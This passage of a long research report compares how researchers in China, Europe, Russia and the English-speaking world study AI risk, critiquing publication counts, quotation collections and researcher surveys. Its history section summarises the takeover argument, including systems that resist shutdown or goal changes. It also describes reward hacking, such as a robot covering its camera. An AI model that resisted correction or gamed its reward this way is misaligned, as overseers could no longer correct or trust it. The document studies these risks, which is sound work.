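If the model was right about eight papers out of ten, every yes becomes 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, which rounds back to yes, and every no stays at 0, so the results don't change. If the model was right about only four papers out of ten, every yes becomes 0.4 and rounds to no, so the topic disappears from the whole group. These are the only two possible outcomes, and a no never becomes a yes, however many real discussions the model missed.

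Because the groups are so unequal in size, a single hand-coded paper could have a large effect. Suppose the model found some topic in 60 percent of the papers in every Chinese group. China's topic share would stay at 60 percent if the model was right about five of the ten test papers from the group of 568, but would drop to about 20 percent if it was right about four.

Multiplying the number of yes labels by the model's precision and dividing by its recall corrects the total without changing the individual labels. If the model labels 200 papers yes with a precision of 0.75, about 150 of those labels are correct. If its recall is 0.9, those 150 are 90 percent of the true total, which is therefore about 167. Estimating precision and recall takes far more hand coding than ten papers per group, because a model that gets eight out of ten right could have a true accuracy anywhere between about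 44 and 97 percent.

Small samples also make the comparison over time less reliable. The European set has only 23 papers from 2015 to 2019, against 575 from the later period. If ten of the 23 discussed uncontrollability, the underlying share among European authors could have been anywhere from about 25 to 65 percent, so a later fall may be real or due to chance. The growth in Chinese scientists' interest in severe harms is uncertain for the same reason, since the earlier period has only 14 papers.

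Jiang's work establishes that uncontrollable AI is regularly discussed in mainstream Chinese journals, and that Chinese and European authors are both concerned about privacy. It gives weaker evidence that Chinese authors discuss uncontrollability more than Europeans do. The result on security is the least trustworthy because of the translation. If the study were repeated with definitions in the prompt, reading all 1,442 papers at 15,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one) would cost about three dollars, since GPT-4o-mini cost 15 cents per million input tokens.

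### Counting AI safety articles by country

The Emerging Technology Observatory, or ETO, a data project at CSET, counts something different. It estimates how many English-language articles on AI safety have at least one author at an institution in a given country. These are its leading countries for 2019 to 2024:

| Country | Articles | Growth, 2019–2024 | Articles among the most-cited tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
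| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 1,643 |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 916 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 264 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 313 |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 100 |

Japan is tenth with 931 articles. Russia does not make the top ten, so it has fewer than that.

The Chinese articles are numerous and often highly cited. About 14 percent are among the most-cited tenth of their year, almost the same rate as for the American articles, and Tsinghua University has more of these highly cited articles than any other institution in the world. These figures are hard to reconcile with the belief that Chinese researchers ignore AI safety.

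ETO defines safety research as work on making AI systems do what they should, "with minimal adverse side effects", once they are in use. This includes aligning and monitoring AI systems, explaining a model's decisions, removing bias from its data and keeping it reliable when its input changes. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* mentions gender bias and data poisoning among the prominent clusters of work. A paper on how stickers can fool a car's traffic-sign reader counts as much as one on stopping a superintelligence. The 6,772 articles therefore show that researchers in China do a lot of work on making AI reliable, but not how many of those researchers fear losing control of it.

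The definition also excludes arguments about what fairness ought to mean, most research on protecting privacy in machine learning, and probably research on public policy. ETO gives an article on how AI might eventually destabilise certain types of government as an example of work that would not count. The count therefore largely omits European legal scholarship on privacy and Chinese work on social stability, and it would omit most Russian work on foreign dependence too, so it can't be used to judge the size of those literatures.

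### What an English-only count hides

According to ETO's *Documentation*, the count covers only articles with an English title or abstract, because Chinese policies have made Chinese-language data hard to obtain. CSET used to include CNKI in its data, and CSET's *Counting AI Research* explains that counts with and without it can differ. ETO warns against using the present figures to judge China's total output.

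*The anglicization of science in China*, by Li, Zheng and Ni, provides the best evidence on how much is missing, though it covers a different set of papers. It examined 2.2 million publications from projects that China's main science foundation approved between 2010 and 2015. It avoided the usual bias of international databases by using the foundation's own records, in which researchers had to report everything they published. Of these publications, 33.8 percent were in Chinese.

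If AI safety research followed that ratio, the count of 6,772 articles would be missing about 3,500 more in Chinese. The gap could be smaller for safety engineering, since scientists and engineers publish in English more than social scientists do. It is surely larger for ethics, law and politics, because the foundation funds little work in those fields.

Li and colleagues found only a small overlap in content between the missing articles and the English ones, so the missing articles are not just translations. Their data stop at 2020, when the Chinese government began to discourage universities from judging researchers by their papers in international journals. Researchers with state funding now have more reason to publish at home, so an English-only count may be missing a growing part of their work.

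Russia's absence from the top ten is even weaker evidence of which risks its academics take seriously. Russian journals publish much of the relevant work in Russian, and papers that raise concerns about information sovereignty would rarely meet ETO's definition of safety in any language.

### Same countries, different rankings

ETO's staff built the count by reading the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and deciding which were about AI safety. They then trained software to imitate their decisions. ETO's *Documentation* for the underlying database reports that when other researchers independently judged 256 of the articles, they agreed with the staff only 75 percent of the time. The software has a precision of 73.1 percent and a recall of 79.8 percent. Applying the correction described above to China's 6,772 articles gives about 6,200. The American figure shrinks in the same proportion,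 so the comparison between the two countries is valid as long as the software makes the same kinds of mistake with both.

Changes in how a dataset is compiled can affect a country's count more than changes in its research output. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* gave the United States 30 percent of about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or some 13,500. The current release gives it 21 percent, or 11,829 articles, for 2019 to 2024. A real decline could hardly explain the lower total, because the periods share five of their six years and much more research was published in 2024 than in 2018. The likelier cause is a change described in ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, which says that author affiliations now come from more accurate data. Someone comparing the two releases might wrongly conclude that American safety research had collapsed. Britain and Germany also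 swapped places between the releases.

The choice of search terms changes the results even more. Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), in *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, searched the Scopus database for the exact phrases "AI safety" and "safe AI" and analysed 608 publications. The table compares their results with those of ETO and of Qiu and colleagues.

| Count | What it counts | US | China | UK | Germany | US articles per Chinese article |
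|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | English-language articles that fit a broad definition of AI safety | 11,829 | 6,772 | 2,471 | 2,588 | 1.7 |
| Qiu and colleagues | English-language articles that mention AI and ethics | 1,033 | 364 | 491 (England only) | 353 | 2.8 |
| Azmi and colleagues | Publications with "AI safety" or "safe AI" | 227 | 49 | 115 | 55 | 4.6 |

China produces almost three times as many safety articles as Britain by ETO's count, but fewer than half as many by the phrase search. The phrase is a label that one research community gives itself, and many people work on reliable AI without using it. The phrase search also finds so few publications that one person can change a country's standing. The University of Louisville ties with Oxford for first place among institutions, with 25 publications each, and the most prolific author, Roman Yampolskiy of Louisville, also has 25.

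The same is true of AI research in general. *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking*, by Murdick, Dunham and Melot, found that which country came out ahead in a simple model depended strongly on how AI research was defined and which data were used.

### Collections of quotations

Many claims about what Chinese experts think rest on quotations. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements from leading technical and policy figures in both countries. They searched Chinese sources first for the usual Chinese term for artificial general intelligence, then for words such as "existential risk" and "alignment". They found, for example, computer scientists at Peking University who wrote that an intelligence explosion would by default end in catastrophe.

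Such a quotation is good evidence against the claim that nobody in China worries about these things, because one counterexample is enough to refute it. It also gives someone organising a dialogue the name of a person to invite.

Wasil and Durgin's search cannot show how common worry about extreme AI risk is. They looked for statements that acknowledge such risks, and they say that they did not search systematically or try to describe the debate over how likely the risks are. A search for experts who call the same risks exaggerated might have found just as many. Even their remark that an "influential minority" of Chinese scholars fears existential risk goes beyond what their method can show, because they didn't count the other scholars.

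Comparisons between countries are even less reliable, because the two lists contain different kinds of text. Wasil and Durgin note that Chinese experts discuss content that violates socialist values, while the Americans do not. The Chinese quotations on this point come from a TC260 technical standard. The American list includes no equivalent standard and consists largely of statements by politicians and testimony to Congress, including testimony by Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal.

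In July 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, compiled a memo with a similar purpose, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Its 12 entries are meant to show that China wants to cooperate. Seven of them quote the Chinese government, its leaders and diplomats, or a declaration that China signed. These seven matter a great deal for negotiations, but they aren't evidence about academics.

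The other five entries involve four scholars, one of whom, Yi Zeng, appears in four of the five. Zeng's warning that a superintelligence might see humans as humans see ants is in both MIRI's memo and Wasil and Durgin's collection, and Zeng also signed the 2023 pause letter. Someone who reads all three documents may think more scholars are involved than there are.

Quotations can be evidence of how common a view is if researchers choose whom to study before looking for quotations. They could list every professor at China's 20 leading computer science departments, look for statements by each one, and record those who dismiss the risk or never mention it. Silence would still be hard to interpret, which is a reason to survey people directly.

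### Checking a count

- If a study gives only national totals, find the number of papers from each discipline and work out how large a gap the mix alone could produce.
- Repeat the search under neighbouring labels. For loss of control, try "AI safety" and "alignment" as well as "ethics", and in Chinese both *shikong* and *tuoli renlei kongzhi*.
- See whether the same rules selected the papers on both sides, including any ranking by relevance.
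- Read the question that the coder or the model actually received, in each language. A bilingual reader should code some papers from both sides.
- Look up the size of the smallest group. With 100 papers a share is uncertain by about 10 percentage points in either direction, and with 23 papers by about 20.
- Find the error rates for each country separately. Equal accuracy is not enough if the model invents discussions in one language and misses them in the other.
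- Check whether a paper that mentions a risk also takes it seriously. Coding each paper as "warns", "dismisses" or "only mentions" would settle this.
- Before comparing two years, make sure that both figures come from the same release of the data.
- For a set of quotations, ask how many people the compilers looked at and what the rest of them said.

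## Asking researchers what worries them

Publication counts miss any worry that a researcher never writes about. An engineer who works on image recognition, for example, might fear mass unemployment but never publish on it. Two teams have therefore asked thousands of AI researchers about risk directly, and their results seem to conflict. In one survey, about 3 percent of respondents named existential risk as their main worry. In the other, the median respondent put the probability of human extinction or a similar disaster at 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. The data also contain some evidence on whether researchers' worries differ by country, though neither team set out to compare countries.

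### The London survey

In June and July 2024, a team at University College London emailed 99,516 randomly selected researchers with recent AI papers on arXiv. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 of the replies. It reports a response rate of 7.6 percent, which seems to count everyone who started the questionnaire. The analysed replies are 4.3 percent of the number invited.

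The respondents worked in 92 countries, with 25 percent in the United States, 11 percent in Britain, 8 percent in China and 29 percent in the European Union. China's share is low, given Hung's estimate that the country produces over a third of the world's AI publications. The questionnaire was in English and went to people who had published papers in English, so the Chinese researchers in the sample already write for foreign readers.

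One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand, giving each up to three labels. Malicious use came first with 10.6 percent, followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and jobs (7.1). Bias came up in 4.5 percent of answers, privacy in 4.0, alignment and control in 4.0, and existential risk in 3.4. Only 0.2 percent, about seven people, named geopolitics.

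This ranking depends partly on how finely the coders divided the topics. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes doing most of the coding and acknowledges that it required subjective judgment. Karanam also writes that the 3 percent figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about alignment or control. The coders had separate labels for advanced AI (2.0 percent), unspecified safety fears (1.6) and human disempowerment (1.0). Adding these to existential risk and alignment gives up to 12 percent, more than any single category. That total is generous, since some answers carried two labels and one person under "advanced AI" only called it the most interesting topic. Merging malicious use with misuse would produce an even larger group, of up to 20 percent. Those two categories are hard to separate, because the team defined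 "misuse" as incorrect or inappropriate use but gave as its example an answer about AI "in the wrong hands".

### Priority is not belief

A question that allows only one answer measures which risk people rank first. Someone may think extinction is quite possible and still name deepfakes, because deepfakes already exist.

The London team's results differ greatly depending on whether respondents named one worry or ticked every harm they thought AI could do. Only 8.8 percent named misinformation as their one worry, but Tech Brew (2025) reports that 77 percent ticked it when they could choose more than one harm, while 65 percent ticked the use of personal data without consent and 59 percent ticked cybercrime. The 3.4 percent figure for existential risk therefore doesn't show that nearly all AI researchers dismiss it, just as the 8.8 percent figure doesn't show that the other 91 percent consider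 misinformation harmless.

To learn what people believe, one has to ask about each danger separately. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, did this in October 2023 and published the results in a journal in 2025. They wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues, offered $50, and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15 percent. Some respondents rated how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The closest matches with the London categories are these:

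| Danger | Named as the one main worry (O’Donovan and colleagues) | Deserves substantial or extreme concern (Grace and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | 73% (dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses) |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | 86% |
| Jobs | 7.1% | 47% (near-full automation leaves most people economically powerless) |
| Inequality | 3.8% | 71% |

Grace and colleagues also asked respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to say how that would turn out. Fifty-eight percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction. This result is compatible with the London survey, because a researcher who expects deepfakes to distort the next election and also sees a 5 percent chance of extinction would have answered "misinformation" in that survey and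 "5 percent" in this one.

### The dispute over asking for probabilities

Several researchers think the 2023 survey's questions were loaded. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, says he declined to take part because many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective and some required respondents to assume that human-level machines will arrive. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part because the questions never specified how AI would kill everyone. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face objected that the mailing list left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Others noted that the survey's funders also support work on existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues add that asking for a probability treats researchers as forecasters and hides how uncertain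 they are.

Grace replied that at least one survey should establish whether researchers consider extinction a real possibility. The team had also tried not to attract only worried researchers, so its invitation mentioned just "the future of AI progress". Only 10.3 percent of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

Survey results can depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports responses to an adapted version of the extinction question from the audience of a Harvard event on the subject. The median answer before the event was between 40 and 60 percent, compared with 5 percent among the AI authors. Nothing suggests that the 2023 sample was skewed nearly that much.

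The critics have a stronger case about wording. Fifty-one percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance that humans would fail to control AI and, as a result, go extinct or permanently lose their power. Only 47 percent did when asked about such a disaster from AI advances of any kind, which should be at least as likely because it includes the first event. That gap could be due to chance. But Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which members of the public gave estimates of AI's existential risk that differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether they first saw examples of low-probability events. The 5 percent median is therefore a poor estimate of the danger, though it is decent evidence that many AI researchers don't call the danger negligible when asked.

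### Ten answers from China

The London survey had about 300 respondents in China. If 3.4 percent of them named existential risk, that is ten people, or nine allowing for those who left the question blank. Even if researchers in China were as worried as everyone else, chance could produce anywhere from about four to 16 such answers in a sample of 300. With ten answers, the true national share could be anywhere from roughly 2 to 6 percent.

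If researchers in China were half as likely as those in the United States to name existential risk (1.7 percent against 3.4), a survey would need about 1,350 respondents from each country to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With China at 8 percent of the sample, that means nearly 17,000 respondents overall.

The tick-list is better suited to comparing countries because its answers are common. If 77 percent of 300 people in China ticked misinformation, the margin of error would be about five points either way. In the published results, however, O'Donovan and colleagues tested whether worries varied with gender, type of employer, optimism, views of the public and belief in human-level AI, but not with country. They did compare researchers in Britain with the rest and found no substantial difference on any major issue. The team's longer report, UCL Centre for Responsible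 Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), lists 13 main findings, none of them about countries, and its first release contained no dataset.

Grace and colleagues report regional differences, though they grouped people by where they took their first degree. On the extinction questions, the median answer was 10 percent for people educated in Asia and 5 percent for those educated in North America or Europe. This is the opposite of the usual account, in which Americans are anxious about AI and Chinese people are optimistic.

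The gap may be less meaningful than it looks. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and between 41 and 51 percent of all respondents gave 10 percent or more. Because opinion is so evenly split, a few more people on one side are enough to move a group's median from 5 to 10. On the question about the overall impact of human-level machines, the median for extremely bad outcomes was 5 percent in every region, and the Asian-educated group gave extremely good outcomes a higher chance (15 percent against 10). The "Asia" group also includes people educated in India, Japan and South Korea, and it counts a Tsinghua graduate working in California as Asian.

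### Students and the public

Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, come closer to measuring Chinese academic opinion. In April 2024 they surveyed 518 students at Peking University and 510 at Tsinghua, China's two most prestigious universities, through online forums open only to current students. Eighty percent thought AI would do more good than harm. Seventeen percent agreed that it could threaten the human race, and 64 percent disagreed.

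The students' other answers complicate this picture. When they ranked the risks of AI, surveillance and loss of privacy got the most first-place votes, and existential risk came second, ahead of misinformation and inequality. Yet when they ranked possible causes of human extinction, misaligned AI came last, behind nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and natural disasters. American adults had also put AI last in a similar poll. The students' concern about privacy also suggests that this worry is not distinctively European.

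The respondents were students of all subjects, not AI researchers, and their views are more than two years old. They also had to give their WeChat IDs to be paid, which may have made some of them cautious. That could have affected their answers on government regulation, which 85 percent supported. It is less likely to explain their answers about extinction, and it would hardly have led them to rank surveillance first.

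*Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), a smaller study sometimes cited as evidence of a German-Chinese contrast, found Germans more cautious about AI and Chinese participants more optimistic. It surveyed a convenience sample of 52 members of the public in Germany and 60 in China. Each person rated 15 of 71 possible developments, so each development got about 11 German ratings and 13 Chinese ones. Perceived risks weighed more heavily in the Chinese participants' overall judgments, counting almost as much as benefits. For the Germans, benefits counted about twice as much as risks. Even if larger samples confirmed these results, they would describe the public in each country, not researchers.

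There seems to be no comparable survey of AI researchers in China from 2025 or 2026, and none from any year of those in Russia. Corvino and Li cite a 2023 Chinese poll of students and scholars in AI-related fields. Seventy-six percent of them thought "strong AI", a term that included both human-level AI and superintelligence, was achievable, though most did not expect it before 2050.

Opinion has probably moved since then. In the 2023 survey, 35 percent of AI authors said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) describes a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The questions differ, so the increase can't be measured exactly, but 2024 figures may be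 a poor guide to what researchers think now.

### Country or belief in AGI

The London team also asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most tasks, is inevitable. Fifty-one percent agreed and 24 percent disagreed. Among those who agreed, 5 percent named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 percent of those who disagreed. Those who disagreed were more likely to worry about hype (10 percent compared with 2 percent).

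Part of this difference is unsurprising, since people who doubt that AGI will ever exist have little reason to fear it. More strikingly, about 95 percent of those who think AGI is inevitable named a different worry. Some people may worry because they expect AGI, while others may have looked into AGI because they were already worried. Grace and colleagues found a similar pattern, with a median extinction estimate of 9 percent among people who had thought a lot about the subject and 5 percent among those who had thought little about it.

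On present evidence, belief in AGI predicts worry better than country does, but only because nobody has published a proper test of the effect of country. The London sample is too small to detect a modest national difference, but it could reveal one as large as the gap between believers and sceptics. If 5 percent of the 940 or so American respondents named existential risk and only 1 percent of those in China did, that would be 47 answers against three, a difference far too large to be chance.

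Such a result would need careful interpretation, because country and belief about AGI may be linked. In the 2023 survey, respondents educated in Asia expected human-level machines 11 years sooner than everyone else, which might explain their higher extinction estimates without any difference in national attitudes to risk. Comparing researchers who share a view of AGI but work in different countries would test this. If Chinese and American believers give the same answers, and so do sceptics from the two countries, the national difference comes from the share of researchers in each country who are believers.

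## English-language research: extinction, misuse and present harms

Only 3.4 percent of the London survey's respondents named existential risk as their main worry, but English-language scholarship has a reputation for being preoccupied with it. That reputation comes from a small literature that philosophers in Britain and the United States started about 25 years ago. There is now a much larger body of technical safety work, which often doesn't mention extinction. The best-known critics of the extinction argument also write in English.

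### How extinction became an academic subject

In 1960, before existential risk was a research field, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines might come to dominate people, in an essay quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, according to *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025). Bostrom later founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Cambridge set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and the Future of Life Institute opened in the United States.

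Bostrom developed the argument about AI alongside Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher who co-founded MIRI. In the form that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* made famous in 2014, it runs roughly like this:

1. Machines could one day outperform people at almost every intellectual task, including the design of better machines.
2. High intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. A very capable system could have any goal at all, even making as many paperclips as possible.
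3. Almost any goal gives a system reasons to stay switched on, gather resources and stop people from changing the goal. Researchers call this *instrumental convergence*.
4. Nobody knows how to write down everything people care about, so any goal that developers specify will leave something out.
5. A system far more capable than people, with a slightly wrong goal, could therefore take what they need to survive. They could not stop it, and they would not get a second try.

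Bostrom thought superintelligence could turn out to be wonderful or catastrophic, and concluded that researchers should solve the control problem before anyone builds it. Yudkowsky is more pessimistic. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares point out that developers don't write down a modern AI's goals. They train it until it behaves well, and it may end up with goals nobody intended. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that any superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone.

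Others in the same literature disagree about the odds. Jehn and colleagues cite the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who found the reasoning logical but objected that it treats a possible outcome as a likely one. They also cite the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who put the chance of such a catastrophe at 5 percent.

Bostrom also argued that preventing extinction should take priority over almost everything else, because extinction would prevent all future lives as well as end present ones. If 800 billion people would live in the future should humanity survive, cutting the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save 800 million of them on average. The same cut would save an average of eight million of the eight billion people alive today. The first figure depends on *longtermism*, the view that the interests of future people matter enormously. Even without that view, the second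 figure would justify a great deal of spending if anyone could show that a project reduced the risk by that much.

This reasoning appealed to effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. The movement's donors paid for much of the field's growth. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried started a large grant programme, the FTX Future Fund, which collapsed within the year along with his exchange. The movement also built online forums, career advice services and fellowships that bring students into the field.

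The money influenced which questions researchers asked. A scholarly chapter, *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, finds that donors have focused unusually heavily on technical problems, such as explaining what happens inside a model, compared with social ones. It also points to a tension in paying for safety work at laboratories racing to build more capable systems.

Much of the resulting research happens outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, which freed them from academia's baggage but may also have deprived them of some of its strengths. Comparisons of national literatures that rely on journal databases therefore miss many of the people most worried about existential risk.

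### How large the extinction literature is

Jehn and colleagues provide the first systematic count. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex for every document containing "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk" (roughly, a risk of killing a significant fraction of humanity), and found 3,437. They then grouped the documents by number of shared references, which removed many that had little to do with the field, such as papers in which "existential risk" referred to an individual's illness. The review covers the remaining 1,105.

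The documents fall into ten clusters: foundations, artificial intelligence, climate change, governance, pandemics, transhumanism, food security after disasters, risk management, reasoning about risk, and biotechnology. AI is the largest, followed closely by climate change. The AI cluster includes papers arguing that AI risk is overstated, as well as papers on near-term harms and on whether machines could deserve moral consideration.

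Research on catastrophic risks of every kind, from all countries, grew from about ten documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. That is still far fewer than the roughly 2,000 AI safety articles a year with an American author in ETO's broad count.

About 60 percent of the publications come from authors in the United States and Britain, with substantial numbers from Germany, Australia and Canada. The search was for two English phrases, so the figure shows where people use Bostrom's vocabulary and doesn't establish that extinction is an Anglophone subject. A Chinese article on the same danger would appear only if its English abstract used one of the phrases, and OpenAlex has added almost nothing from CNKI for years.

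The field also has critics among its own members. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, a co-author of the bibliometric study, have argued that the field relies too much on techno-utopian ideas and should make its policy recommendations more democratic.

### The move into machine learning

In 2016 researchers from Google, OpenAI and two American universities published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned the philosophical worry into problems engineers could work on. One is *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well without doing the task. For example, a cleaning robot that earns points for seeing no dirt might cover its camera. Another is *scalable oversight*, or how people can check work that is too long or too difficult for them to judge.

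These problems matter whether or not anyone expects extinction, so researchers could write about them without mentioning it. As late as 2020, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, by Critch and Krueger, observed that no technical research agenda they knew of discussed existential risk explicitly and at length. It is often unclear from the text of a paper on reward hacking whether the writer fears extinction or just wants to make ordinary products work better.

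In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) use the breadth of AI safety research to argue that the field was never only about extinction. They searched two databases in November 2023 for papers on AI that included words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", added others by following citations, and kept 383. The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, such as an image classifier failing on a blurred photo. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, including whether an AI would accept correction.

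The finding partly reflects how the review searched. "Robust" is a standard engineering word, and the review leaves out the forums and most of the preprints where people discuss extinction. The review does show that peer-reviewed work on safe AI covers far more than catastrophe. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh worry that equating safety with extinction drives away researchers who doubt the extinction argument but care about reliable systems.

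Part of this dispute is over what the term "AI safety" covers. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition under which AI safety is any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Testing hiring software for sexism would then count, though many self-described safety researchers would not consider it part of their field.

The label "AI safety" has spread quickly. Azmi and colleagues searched Scopus and found "AI safety" or "safe AI" in two publications from 2016, 198 from 2024 and 120 from the first half of 2025. Three quarters of the publications were in outlets that Scopus classes as computer science.

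### Research on present harms

The rival tradition, usually called AI ethics, starts with systems that companies and governments already use. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, which tested three commercial programs that classify a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women, but no more than 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men.

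Gebru later co-wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which criticised the race to build ever larger language models for the environmental harm it causes and because the models absorb prejudices from web text. Gebru lost her job at Google in a dispute over the paper, and many researchers took this as proof of how much power companies have over research on their own products.

The field's two main conferences both began in 2018. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, also by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, sorts the conferences' papers into 60 kinds of risk. These include the mistreatment of the low-paid workers who label training data, software that manages employees, facial recognition, and automated decisions that people cannot appeal.

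Safety and ethics researchers explain AI failures differently. Suppose a bank's AI turns down creditworthy applicants from poor districts. A safety researcher would probably look for a badly specified objective, such as one that only minimises defaults. An ethics researcher would ask who chose the objective, what past discrimination is reflected in the data, and how a rejected applicant can complain.

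### How separate the two fields are

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller measured how separate the two fields are. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025, then kept the 6,442 that matched at least one of 216 keywords and that a language model judged to be about safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 contained only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both. Ethics research is therefore at least as large as safety research at these venues, but two specialist ethics conferences supplied 1,349 of the papers, and a different choice of venues would change the balance.

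The main measure is *homophily*, the fraction of co-author links that join two people from the same side. Among authors with at least two papers, it was 83.1 percent. It would be about 50 percent if people chose co-authors without regard to side.

That is a real separation, but the 83.1 percent figure may leave out researchers who had used keywords from both lists and so belonged to neither side. They made up 2,328 of the 4,564 authors. Roytburg and Miller also report homophily of 73.5 percent for safety researchers and 68.2 percent for ethics researchers. Those two numbers produce exactly 83.1 percent overall if every link counted is between two safety researchers, two ethics researchers, or one of each. Mixed authors were apparently either left out of the calculation or assigned to the side they leaned towards. If they were left out, the result describes fewer than half of the core researchers.

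Authors who work on both safety and ethics, and who have many co-authors, connect the two fields. A professor who writes about jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) with one group and about hiring bias with another links the two groups. Roytburg and Miller find that 58 percent of the shortest paths between the fields run through 1 percent of authors, and they call this connection fragile. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, 52.9 percent of the paths still ran through the top 1 percent. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few people having a great many co-authors, which has little to do with safety and ethics.

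The 2025 preprint of *Mind the Gap!* makes the gap look smaller still. It counts how often a chain of five or fewer co-authorships connects two people:

| Pair | Connected within five steps |
|---|---|
| Two safety researchers | 23.6% |
| Two ethics researchers | 15.0% |
| One of each | 16.9% |

An ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be connected to a given safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. Still, the share of ethics-safety pairs that are connected is below the 21.5 percent expected if the labels were assigned at random, so the two groups remain somewhat separate.

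Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score how 3,536 AI safety and AI ethics papers published up to July 2025 engaged with the other field. The model classed 95.4 percent as disengaged. Only 32 papers attacked the other field, 26 of them from ethics, while 59 tried to build something that served both. The two fields engage with each other mostly on values, such as whose preferences a chatbot should learn, and almost never on technical robustness.

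"Disengaged" is too harsh a word here, since a paper on noisy images has no particular reason to discuss racism. The scores are also uncertain, because the two researchers at first agreed with the model only moderately, and agreement rose after they read its reasons and changed some of their own scores. The finding that open attacks are rare is firmer, and it suggests that the public quarrel involves few papers.

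### What they argue about

Many ethics researchers think that talk of extinction distracts from harms that are already happening. They argue that money and attention are limited, and that people denied a loan or a job by a faulty algorithm should not have to wait for help while philosophers debate the future of humanity. Talk of extinction may also benefit AI companies, because it makes their products sound immensely powerful and blames the machine instead of its owner. Some add that people who fear losing control of AI are assuming abilities that deployed systems often lack.

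Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, the Zurich universities' digitalisation initiative. Reading about an AI apocalypse made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present problems. The University of Zurich quotes Gilardi as concluding that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

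The participants in these experiments were members of the public, who can worry about two risks at once, whereas a foundation with a fixed budget can't spend the same dollar on both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review, still describes the distraction claim as contested because the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Comparing a funder's grants before and after it took up existential risk would be a better test.

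*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), by Swoboda and colleagues, questions one version of the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, namely that it does so by increasing hype and investment. Swoboda and colleagues think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused the investment, and the investment caused the fear. They also ask why more investment would necessarily stop anyone from dealing with bias.

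The safety side's best argument is that societies usually learn to regulate a technology from its accidents, but could not learn from one that killed everyone or left people permanently powerless. Waiting for documented harm is sensible for loan software, but on this argument it would be a mistake for risks of that kind. Ethics researchers can reply that the same reasoning would justify spending on any imaginable disaster. The argument therefore needs some evidence that the disaster is likely, and estimates of that likelihood differ widely.

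Some safety researchers also complain that demands for "justice" or "inclusion" are too vague to build into a model. The criticism applies to some of the literature but hardly to *Gender Shades*, which reported error rates that companies could reduce. Alignment research faces a similar difficulty, since a model that does what its developers intend may still harm people they didn't consult.

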